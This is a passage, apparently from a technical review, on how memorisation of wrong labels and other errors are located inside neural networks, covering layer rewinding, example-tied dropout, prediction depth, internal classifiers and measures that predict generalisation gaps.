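Maini and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They trained two residual networks and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. In the main experiments, 10% of the labels were wrong.

First, they compared the gradients from mislabelled and correctly labelled examples. The mislabelled examples made up only a tenth of the data but contributed about as much to the size of the gradients as all the correctly labelled ones together. No layer received noticeably more from the mislabelled examples than the others did. While a small residual network, ResNet-9, was memorising the wrong labels, the gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 for most of that time.

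In the rewinding experiment described earlier, the networks mostly retained the wrong labels they had learned, even when their last layers were reset to weights from before epoch 30. At that point in normal training, the networks had learned fewer than 20% of these labels. The layers that mattered varied with the network and the dataset. In ResNet-50, for instance, the most important group of layers was the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.

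Because these layers also mattered for correctly labelled examples, Maini and colleagues added a retraining test. They reset one layer to its starting values, froze the others, and trained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, accuracy on the wrong labels returned to nearly 100%. The other layers must have held the information about which wrong label each mislabelled example had, because the reset layer was retrained without those examples and could not have learned their labels from the correctly labelled ones.

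The test can show that a layer was not needed for memorisation, but it cannot show that the layer was needed. If the network does not return to predicting the wrong labels, the retrained layer may have settled on a different solution that also fits the clean data. When Maini and colleagues retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the wrong labels passed 70% but ended below 10%. They treat the temporary peak as enough to show that the layer was not needed for memorisation.

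### How few nodes hold a wrong label?

Maini and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of nodes (whole channels, in convolutional layers) that a network needs to give an example its training label. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, they switched off the most important node, then the next, until the prediction changed. They also tried to keep the loss low on other training images, to avoid choosing nodes that the entire network depends on.

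Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 nodes for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The nodes were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a few nodes dispersed through the network.

The difference in the number of nodes removed may partly reflect how easily a memorised answer can be changed. A picture of a 3 labelled "8" still has the features of a 3, which favour its true class. Suppose the network scores it 10 for "8" and 9 for "3", while a correctly labelled 3 gets 10 for "3" and 5 for the next class. If each important node adds 2 to the winning score, removing one node changes the prediction for the mislabelled image, but it takes three to change the prediction for the correctly labelled one. The two predictions could still depend on equally many nodes.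 Removing the nodes for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on other training images by less, but this is partly expected because the search removed a third as many nodes.

### Example-tied dropout

If a few nodes are enough to memorise a wrong label, it may be possible to choose them in advance. The modified training mentioned earlier, which Maini and colleagues call example-tied dropout, does this by dividing the nodes in each layer into two groups. The "generalisation" nodes are always on. Each training example has its own fixed selection of "memorisation" nodes, which are on only when the network trains on that example. All memorisation nodes are off at test time.

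In a layer with 100 channels, for instance, 40 might always be on, and each picture might have its own small selection from the other 60. Features that help with many pictures can develop in the 40 shared channels, which every picture updates. In those channels, the updates from a single mislabelled picture conflict with the updates from other pictures, but there is less conflict in channels that few other pictures use.

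The table gives accuracies (%) for ResNet-9, trained with 10% wrong labels, before and after switching off the memorisation nodes.

| Data | Clean training examples | Wrong training labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to the rate expected of a network that had memorised no wrong labels. The network's test accuracy is 82.7%, so it gets 17.3% of images wrong. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the nine other classes, its predictions would match a randomly chosen wrong label by chance on about 1.9% of all images.

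The gap between clean training accuracy and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 20.6 points to 8.1, mostly because clean training accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Test accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Most of the clean images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset.

Having fewer active nodes doesn't by itself explain the result. With comparable settings, ordinary dropout and a sparse network still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

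*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, giving each training text its own set of "sink" nodes. When a small model was trained repeatedly on one text, that text's sink nodes memorised it and were protected from forgetting it between repetitions. This supports the explanation that memorised details accumulate in nodes that other examples rarely update. *FairDropout* (2025) uses example-tied dropout for a different problem, where a network does badly on minority groups because it relies on misleading features common in the training data.

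### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues' main result is about test accuracy, whereas Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still gave the wrong training labels. Rewinding a late layer could improve accuracy on new images and still leave most of the memorised labels intact, because a memorised image may have distinctive features in the earlier layers that new images lack. Reporting both measures for the same rewound networks would show how much of the disagreement remains when the results are compared on the same measure.

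Compensation between layers matters at least as much. If two late layers each contain enough information to produce a wrong label, resetting either one alone changes nothing. Resetting one layer at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, even though resetting them together would erase the label. Maini and colleagues' results thus show that no single late layer is necessary in most of their networks, but the late layers may still be necessary as a group.

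Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels wrong. They then replaced blocks of neighbouring layers with the same layers from a model trained on the correct labels, or reset the blocks and retrained them on clean examples. Changing a single layer usually made the model forget less than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two cases they describe in detail, they had to change 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to reverse memorisation fully.

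They also tested whether such methods can find memorisation when its location is known. They trained a model on two tasks, letting the one with wrong labels change only two chosen layers while the other changed all of them. Replacing or retraining layers almost always identified the right ones. Probes and gradient sizes picked a correct layer first only a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. This is a good reason to trust interventions more than probes and to give less weight to Maini and colleagues' gradient comparison. However, the test favours layer-by-layer methods because it confined the memorisation to whole layers.

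The location also depended on the task. Early layers mattered most for judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the first and middle layers mattered most for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. In general, the better a model generalised on a task, the more its deeper layers mattered for memorising wrong labels. If this holds for images too, we should expect studies that use different datasets to identify different layers as important.

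Memorisation of atypical images seems even more dispersed across layers than memorisation of wrong labels. Maini and colleagues repeated their tests on correctly labelled but atypical images, which networks usually get wrong unless trained on them. They could reset any layer of ResNet-9 and retrain it on typical images alone, and the network would again classify the atypical ones correctly. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a similar result for minority groups in the training data. The nodes whose removal most hurt performance on these groups were spread over several early layers instead of the last few.

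Architecture probably explains less, since Stephenson and colleagues report similar results for a residual network and VGG-16. Skip connections could make any one layer of a residual network easier to replace, but they can't be the whole explanation. Stephenson and colleagues also trained their networks for up to 1,000 epochs, compared with 50 for Maini and colleagues, and on 100 or more classes instead of ten. None of these experiments varies these factors one at a time.

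Where a network appears to store wrong labels may also depend on whether one examines nodes or layers. A few nodes in each of many layers could hold these labels, while most of the separation between them still happens in the later layers. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training image a second, random label and trained small classifiers at each depth of a vision transformer to predict it, without affecting the rest of the network. Classifiers placed after the first block got almost none of the labels right, but a single linear layer at the end of the network got about 70% right. Features that identify individual images are thus much easier to read late in the network, even if many layers help to build them.

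Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that discouraged the network from learning such features. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose to 68.5%, 1.5% above the baseline. With a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the penalty also reduced random-label accuracy to chance, but test accuracy fell. Preventing a network from memorising individual examples therefore doesn't always improve generalisation.

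### Memorised images in diffusion models

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a prompt remains. Some of these models reproduce certain training pictures almost exactly. Earlier work proposed removing such pictures from the model by pruning, which here means finding a small set of weights responsible for reproducing them and setting those weights to zero.

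Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, tested two pruning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before pruning, the model reproduced 98% of the memorised pictures from their original prompts. After pruning, it reproduced 20% with the first method and none with the second. When the researchers searched for other inputs, the pruned models reproduced 99% and 72% respectively. The same search almost never produced pictures that the model had not memorised, so the memorised pictures must still have been in the weights.

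Kowalczuk and colleagues call the locality of memorisation an illusion. Different inputs that produced the same picture led to very different activations. The two pruning methods chose different weights depending on the input, and disagreed about which layers were involved. Fine-tuning the whole model, using many inputs for each picture, cut the share of pictures it could still reproduce to 2%.

The results convincingly show that these pruning methods block one way of producing a picture without removing the picture from the model. They are weaker evidence that no small set of weights could be responsible for a picture, because both methods choose weights by their activity on particular inputs and may have missed the right ones. Pruning ten times as many weights with one of the methods did remove the pictures, but it badly damaged the model's other images.

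The same problem could affect the search for critical nodes in classifiers. Maini and colleagues found about five nodes that changed the prediction for one image with a little added noise. A rotated or cropped version might still get the memorised label through other nodes. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) claims only that its method stops a model from continuing a given opening with a memorised text, not that it removes the underlying information.

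### Where a repair works and where the error arose

Even a repair that removes the error completely does not show where the error came from. For example, suppose a network has two weights in a row, and its output, w₂ × w₁ × x, should equal x. If training has left w₁ at 2 and w₂ at 1, the output is twice as large as it should be. Setting w₁ to 1 fixes this, but so does setting w₂ to 0.5, even though w₂ never changed from its correct value. Correcting a weight can also introduce an error. If w₂ has already adapted to 0.5 to compensate for w₁ being 2, the output is right, and setting w₁ to 1 halves it.

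Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They used 652 facts the model got right, such as which country a city is in. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, restored the original activations around one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of a single layer to make the model give a false answer.

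Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better where restoring activations has a larger effect, as they should if the layer that stores a fact is the best place to change it. The correlation between restoration effect and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded almost equally well in every layer tried except the last. A successful edit at one layer is therefore very weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

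The same caution applies to overfitting. Rewinding the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 repairs the network well, and Ketha and Ramaswamy found that replacing the read-out weights with VeLPIC vectors does too. Neither result shows which layer began to fit the wrong labels first.

Comparing a network just before and just after it memorises wrong labels gives better evidence of where the error originates. Du and colleagues did this with their small transformer for four-digit addition. They ran the later version of the model with one layer's activations replaced by those from the earlier version, to see whether it still gave the memorised wrong answers. Replacing activations in the higher layers had the largest effect. In the lower layers, even activations from an unrelated problem did only mild harm. A more direct test would freeze chosen layers just before memorisation begins and continue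 training on the same wrong labels. If the network memorised them just as easily, changes in the frozen layers would not be necessary for the error to arise, although they might still contribute to it in ordinary training.

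## The layer at which a single example goes wrong

Probing, rewinding and retraining a layer usually give averages over many examples, and an average can hide changes in opposite directions. If probes at the third and sixth layers each classify 80 of 100 test pictures correctly, they may be correct on the same 80, or the sixth-layer probe may correctly classify ten pictures that the third-layer probe got wrong and misclassify ten that it got right. Telling these cases apart requires recording the internal classifier's prediction at every layer for each picture.

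### Two misclassified pictures

Suppose a six-layer network classifies two pictures of cats, P and Q, as dogs. The table gives invented predictions from an internal classifier at each layer.

| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Q | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |

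A simple classifier labels P correctly from the features in the first three layers, but the fourth layer rearranges them so that P ends up among the dogs. Perhaps P shows a collar, which was more common on dogs in the training set. The fourth layer is a natural place to look for the cause, but an earlier layer may have supplied the misleading feature. P may also lie near the boundary between cats and dogs at every layer, in which case a very small change could move it to either side.

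None of these classifiers predicts Q's label, so stopping at an earlier layer would not help. The picture may show a cat that looks like a dog, it may show a dog mislabelled as a cat, or the training set may have contained no similar cats. More data or a corrected label seems a better remedy than changing one layer.

A third picture might get the answers frog, deer, dog, deer, dog, dog. Like Q, it is misclassified at every layer, but it doesn't consistently resemble any one class. Recording only whether each answer is right or wrong would miss this difference.

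### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* to measure how early in its layers a network settles on its answer for an example. They place nearest-neighbour probes at the input, after each main layer or block, and after the final softmax. Each probe uses the 30 closest training images. An example's prediction depth is the earliest point at which the probe and all later probes match the network's final prediction.

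In the invented example, the prediction depth is 4 for P, 1 for Q and 5 for the third picture. The calculation uses the network's prediction, not the true class, so it also works for unlabelled images. A low depth means the answer settled in an early layer, though it may still be wrong, as with Q.

Baldock and colleagues considered logistic regression probes, but on VGG-16 these could separate the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly after the first convolution. Nearest-neighbour probes are much less flexible, since a training image's own label can count for at most one of the 30 votes.

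They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a fully connected network on each of four image datasets. For each combination they trained 250 networks and held out a different random tenth of the training images each time, so each image was new to about 25 of the networks. They found that prediction depth was related to several other properties:

- **Difficulty.** In ResNet-18, the average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches most people's idea of how hard these datasets are. Images with a high depth tended to be confusing or mislabelled.
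- **Accuracy.** Answers that settled in early layers were more likely to be right. Different networks also agreed on them more often, though sometimes on the wrong class.
- **Time of learning.** Images with a low depth usually reached their final prediction earlier in training.
- **Margin.** For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the difference between the two highest output scores. The correlation was −0.69 with the logarithm of the estimated smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction.

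Prediction depths were similar across random starting points and between the two convolutional networks, but less similar between VGG-16 and the fully connected network. Prediction depth therefore depends on the image as well as the network.

These correlations don't mean that forcing answers to settle earlier would make them more accurate. Baldock and colleagues reject that conclusion and would not expect a network with frozen later layers to generalise well.

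### Images that are hard for different reasons

An image can have very different depths in networks that trained on it and networks that did not. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to distinguish four extreme cases, which they illustrated with bird images from CIFAR-10.

| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Description | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
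| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

When held out, the ostriches tend to follow the same path as P, starting among images of their true class and drifting towards another class in later layers. For the 100 images that best fitted this description, Baldock and colleagues replaced the network's answers with those of the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%.

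This gain depends on knowing which images to choose, and that requires their labels, because an image has a low depth in training when the early probes already give it its training label. Leaving out a single image probably changes the early layers very little, so choosing images this way largely guarantees that the layer-4 probe will do well on them. For an unlabelled ostrich, we would know only that the network settled on its answer late, which is equally true of the blurred photographs.

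### Shallow-Deep Networks

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how common P's pattern is among ordinary errors by attaching six internal classifiers to convolutional networks, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier shrinks the layer's grids of activations to at most 4 by 4 and passes the result to a single fully connected layer. They trained these classifiers either on a finished network with its weights frozen, which makes them probes, or together with the network from the start.

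The main example is a frozen VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which misclassified 41% of the test images. At least one internal classifier was right in about two in five of these errors, or 16% of all test images. Across all the networks and datasets, this share of errors reached about half.

Kaya and colleagues say a network is "overthinking" when it could have given the right answer before its last layer. Often this only wastes computation, because the final answer is also right. They call overthinking destructive when a correct internal prediction turns into a wrong final one.

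They also examined a VGG-16 whose errors had a known cause, a hidden "backdoor" that made it classify almost any CIFAR-10 picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the network itself 12%. The square therefore changed the prediction mainly in the last part of the network, although the features that detect it may have formed earlier.

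### Choosing the layer in hindsight

VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet would rise to 75% if an image counted as correct whenever any of the seven classifiers got it right. Kaya and colleagues call this the cumulative accuracy. Calculating it requires the true labels, but the table compares it with methods that don't need the true label of the image being classified.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy (%) |
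|---|---|
| Always use the network's final answer | 58.6 |
| Always use the sixth internal classifier | 59.3 |
| Use the first classifier that is confident enough | 60.4 |
| Count the image as correct if any classifier is right | 75 |

Even with the best threshold, the confidence rule achieved only about a ninth of the gain that looks possible in hindsight. One reason is that correct predictions later overturned by deeper layers had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the rule tended to skip the answers it should have kept. It did much better on the backdoored network, where it raised accuracy on pictures with the white square from 12% to 84%.

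Choosing a layer in hindsight can also produce apparent gains by chance. Suppose an image looks equally like a cat and a dog at every layer, and each classifier guesses independently at random. If the final answer is wrong, the chance that at least one of six earlier answers was right is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. The image would count as one that the network first classified correctly and then got wrong, although no layer could tell the two classes apart. Real internal classifiers are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of classifiers.

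Looking only at spoiled answers also ignores the errors that later layers correct. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, measured both in TabPFN-3, a pretrained model that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. *Retention* is the share of correct answers at an early layer that are still correct at the end, and *rescue* is the share of early errors that become correct. If A is the accuracy at the early layer, then

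change in accuracy = (1 − A) × rescue − A × (1 − retention).

For example, suppose the internal classifier's accuracy A is 60%, rescue is 40% and retention is 90%. The later layers then correct 16% of all examples and turn 6% from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 10 points. Stopping early would keep the 6% right but leave the 16% wrong.

Across 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions had stopped changing by the tenth of 24 layers. Ambiguous rows, which lie close to rows of other classes, gained the most accuracy from the remaining layers because they had more early errors to correct, even though each of those errors was less likely to be corrected. Gong, Gu and colleagues point out that one knows when a prediction has stopped changing only after running every layer, so this depth cannot be used to decide when to stop.

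### Encoder errors and head errors

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) divided a network into two parts, rather than comparing many layers, and asked which part was responsible for each error. Their network was a ResNet-18 trained to sort pictures from RIVAL10, a subset of ImageNet, into ten classes such as trucks, ships and frogs. The first part, the encoder, is everything up to the last representation, a list of 512 numbers. The second part, the head, is the linear read-out that follows. The network misclassified 163 of about 5,000 test pictures.

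As a reference they used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by finding which caption, such as "an image of a truck", is closest to its own representation of the picture. Hu and colleagues fitted a map

r(z) = Mz + d

that turns the ResNet's representation z into an approximation of CLIP's representation of the same picture. For each error, they then compared CLIP's answer for the picture itself with its answer for the mapped representation. If the answers differed, they blamed the encoder. If both were right, the encoder had apparently done its job, and they blamed the head. In one case, both answers were "ship" but the network's output was "dog", so this was a head error.

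The method assigned 61 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. CLIP misclassified the other 18 pictures, so it could not serve as a reference for them. The head's share of the errors could be from 52% to 63%, depending on where those 18 belong.

To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged parts of the network by randomising some weights.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
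| None | 61 | 84 |
| Two nodes in every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third residual block, treated as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Third residual block, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The method usually attributed errors to the right part when the damage affected the whole encoder or only the head. This is a fairly easy test, because damaging the head leaves the encoder's representations unchanged, and CLIP could already read nearly all of them. The method did worse when the damage affected a single block, which is closer to a realistic fault. With the third block counted as part of the encoder, every new error came from the encoder, but the method attributed 72% of the errors to the head.

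CLIP picks the caption with the smallest angle to the mapped representation, and the map is linear apart from a constant, so together they amount to a second linear read-out of the same 512 numbers that the original head uses. A "head error" therefore means that this second read-out classifies the image correctly and the original head does not. Damage to the encoder can cause such an error if it changes the original head's answer but not the second read-out's.

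The hindsight problem also applies here, because the 84 head errors come only from pictures that the network got wrong. If Hu and colleagues used the same map throughout, the row for the damaged head implies that the substitute misclassified at least 101 pictures. At most 61 of these were among the network's original errors, so replacing the head with the substitute would then correct 84 pictures but misclassify at least 40 that the original head got right.

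The results also depend on how well CLIP and the map work. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations of test pictures, so some "encoder errors" may be errors in the map. CLIP has weaknesses too, and its accuracy fell to 14.8% when Hu and colleagues changed the pictures' brightness. They tested only one network on one dataset.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between layers can be useful even if nobody knows which layer to trust, because it can warn that an answer is unreliable. Kaya and colleagues' confusion score adds up the differences between the final classifier's probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

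confusion = Σ_i Σ_c |p_final(c) − p_i(c)|,

where i runs over the internal classifiers and c over the classes. On Tiny ImageNet, only 5.5% of VGG-16's errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction. By comparison, 24% of the errors had a higher output confidence than the average correct prediction. Disagreement thus exposed many errors that the network's own confidence would have hidden.

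Recent work applies the same idea to other kinds of model. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes a language model's path through its layers with eleven numbers, and a linear probe on these numbers predicted errors better than output confidence in nearly all settings tested. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions, and it is unknown whether the same features work across models and tasks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and found that yes/no answers flipped between layers more often when the picture was noisier or the object less prominent. *Diagnosing GNN Failure Modes with Layer-Wise Probe Entropy* (2026) instead measures how evenly each layer's probe spreads its probabilities over the classes, which requires no label for the example being checked.

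Correcting the answers is harder than flagging them. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked language models whether hospital notes showed that a patient had a particular disease. They applied the model's own read-out to its intermediate layers to see which answer it favoured at each depth. When early and late layers favoured different answers, correct and incorrect predictions followed the same paths across the layers, so they left those answers alone and adjusted only some of the cases in which the layers agreed. This fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers. Because correct answers were far more common, only about two errors were fixed for each correct answer broken.

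The direction of the change may help in narrower settings. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave models a picture with a false description, such as a red car described as blue. In 85% of the failures, the model's preference shifted towards the description in later layers, while in 89% of the successes it shifted towards the picture. Part of this contrast follows from defining a failure as ending up with the described answer. Their correction restores an earlier answer only if the model was confident in it and then largely abandoned it. It improved accuracy on such conflicts by up to 9.4 points.

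A training image's label is most suspect when the network, tested with that image held out, settles on a different class in an early layer. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a tool for inspecting difficult cases, which displays an image's prediction depth and how much its nearest neighbours disagree at each layer. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, use only the last hidden layer. They model each class of medical images as a bell-shaped distribution and flag an image if it fits the other class much better than its own. In one example, fine-tuning the network on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

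A flag is a reason to inspect an image rather than delete it automatically. Baldock and colleagues found that networks process mislabelled images much like correctly labelled images that resemble another class, and images from rare subgroups much like ambiguous ones. Automatic filtering could therefore remove the unusual examples a network most needs in order to classify similar ones correctly.

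## Comparing many networks: do internal measures predict the generalisation gap?

Following single examples through a network can suggest where an answer goes wrong, but it can't show whether an internal measure tracks generalisation across networks. Davel's summary-layer study compared only two networks. A harder test is to take hundreds of networks with similar training accuracy and check whether a measure calculated without test data ranks their generalisation gaps correctly. Several measures do much better than chance, but their success depends heavily on the choice of layer, and one of the best doesn't use the hidden layers' activations.

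### Distance to the decision boundary

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, used margins. An example's margin at a layer is the shortest distance its representation would have to move to change the network's answer. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so they treated the output scores as linear near the example:

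d = (f_i(x_l) − f_j(x_l)) / ‖∇f_i(x_l) − ∇f_j(x_l)‖.

Here x_l is the representation at layer l, f_i is the score of the correct class and f_j is the highest score among the other classes. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which moving x_l can reduce that lead. If the lead is 6 and can shrink by 3 per unit of distance, the margin is about 2.

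Rescaling a layer changes its margins without changing the network's function. To correct for this, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues added up the variances of the layer's activations and divided each margin by the square root of the total. They then summarised the margins of correctly classified training examples with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and a lower and an upper limit for the typical range. Doing this at the input and three hidden layers gave 20 numbers per network, θ₁ to θ₂₀, which they entered into a linear regression:

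predicted gap = b + Σ_k a_k log θ_k.

They fitted b and the weights a_k to networks whose gaps they knew. Networks with larger margins generally had smaller gaps. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains. The "fitted" column corrects R² for the number of features. The "held-out" column averages R² over ten splits, each testing the regression on a tenth of the networks.

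| Networks | Number | Gaps (points) | R², fitted | R², held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

For the nine-layer networks, an earlier kind of margin measured only at the output reached 0.73.

These fits are impressive, but the test was easier than it looks. No CIFAR-100 network had a test accuracy above 73%, so one with a gap of 1 point had a training accuracy of at most 74%. Training accuracy alone might therefore have predicted much of the gap, but Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues did not use it as a baseline. They also trained each combination of settings two or three times. Unless they kept these repeats together when splitting the data, most held-out networks had the same settings as a network used for fitting.

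### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) set a stricter test. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. There were eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. Each contained networks of one general design, trained on one set of images, such as CIFAR-10, house numbers, flowers or pets. Entrants could download tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on tasks 4 and 5, but only tasks 6 to 9 decided the winner.

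The organisers trained all the networks to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed training loss, so training accuracy was of little use for predicting the generalisation gap. Within a task, the networks differed in their hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as depth, width, dropout, weight decay and batch size.

A poor measure can look good if it tracks a hyperparameter. Suppose the deeper networks in a task generalise better. A measure that only counts layers would then rank the networks fairly well, but it could not distinguish between networks of the same depth.

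The competition's score, based on conditional mutual information, guards against this. It looks at every pair of networks and calculates how much the measure's ordering of the pair reveals about the ordering of their gaps. It does so separately within groups of networks that share certain hyperparameters, H, and averages over the groups:

score = 100 × min over H of [I(gap order; measure order | H) / entropy(gap order | H)].

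Because the score is a minimum, a measure scores well only if it stays informative whichever hyperparameters are held fixed. The number of layers scores zero because it is uninformative once H includes depth. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity that depends on a network's architecture, scored 0.00 on both public tasks.

The organisers describe the score as a test of whether a measure is causally informative about generalisation. It rules out the listed hyperparameters as the whole explanation, but not other causes that affect both the measure and generalisation, such as differences that arise by chance during training.

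Scores on this scale look low. If a measure orders a share q of the pairs correctly in every group, its score is

100 × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)],

ignoring ties. Ordering 75% of pairs correctly gives a score of 19, and 90% gives 53. A measure that got every pair the wrong way round would score 100, because its orderings would still be perfectly informative.

### Clusters and blended images

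Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which averaged 22.9 on the final tasks. This score corresponds to ordering just over 77% of pairs correctly. Their measure was the product of two others, only one of which uses information from inside the network.

The internal part is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class at a layer with the distance between classes:

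DB = (1/K) Σ_i max over j ≠ i of (S_i + S_j) / M_ij.

S_i is the spread of class i around its average representation, M_ij is the distance between the averages of classes i and j, and K is the number of classes. Two classes with spreads of 1 and 2 have an index of 0.5 if their averages are 6 units apart, and 1 if they are 3 units apart. A lower index means tighter, better separated clusters.

The other part blends two training images of the same class in equal proportions and records how often the network misclassifies the blend. A network that has fitted wrong labels should do badly on this test, because some pairs with the same label show different things.

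| Measure | Score on task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Score on task 2 (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster index, first layer | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Cluster index, third layer from the end | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Errors on blended images | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Winning product | 0.0 | 32.1 |

The winning measure scored zero on the public CIFAR-10 task. On the final tasks, its scores ranged from 9.2 for Fashion-MNIST to 44.0 for flowers. Natekar and Sharma had no separate scores for its two parts on those tasks, so it is unclear how much the clusters contributed.

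Computing the cluster index at a later layer raised its score on task 1 from 1.8 to 25.2. Natekar and Sharma chose that layer using their knowledge of the public tasks. For unfamiliar networks, they recommended the first layer, which is easier to compare across architectures.

Rajagopal, Madala and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Visualizing Generalization in UNets*, found that the index was inconsistent across convolutional layers. Of two networks from the competition, with test accuracies of 86.3% and 69.0%, the more accurate one had the worse index in some layers. The index worked mainly in fully connected layers, so it was poorly suited to networks made up almost entirely of convolutional layers.

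They suggest two reasons. A convolutional layer's representation of a whole image has so many dimensions that distances between images become unreliable. Each node also responds to only part of the image, so the image's label may not describe what the node detects, such as a patch of grass that could appear behind a dog or a horse.

Rajagopal and colleagues therefore analysed small patches. One of their measures, "confidence", is high when patches from new images lie where patches from the training images are dense. It needs new images but no labels. Among the deeper networks of task 1, confidence had a correlation of −0.89 with test accuracy, so networks with higher confidence tended to generalise worse. This surprised the researchers, and they don't explain it.

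In their main experiment, the correlation was similar, at −0.88, across 128 versions of a network that outlines the prostate in medical scans. These versions were saved after each of the 32 epochs in only four training runs. If accuracy improved steadily during training, any quantity that also changed steadily would correlate with it. The competition's score was designed to exclude this kind of confounding.

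### Margins at the input

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested margins on all 550 of the competition's networks. They used the average margin over up to 5,000 training images, with no regression, and measured success by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A value of 0.66 means that 83% of pairs are in the right order.

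| Margin | Average correlation | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Average over all hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Input, constrained | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

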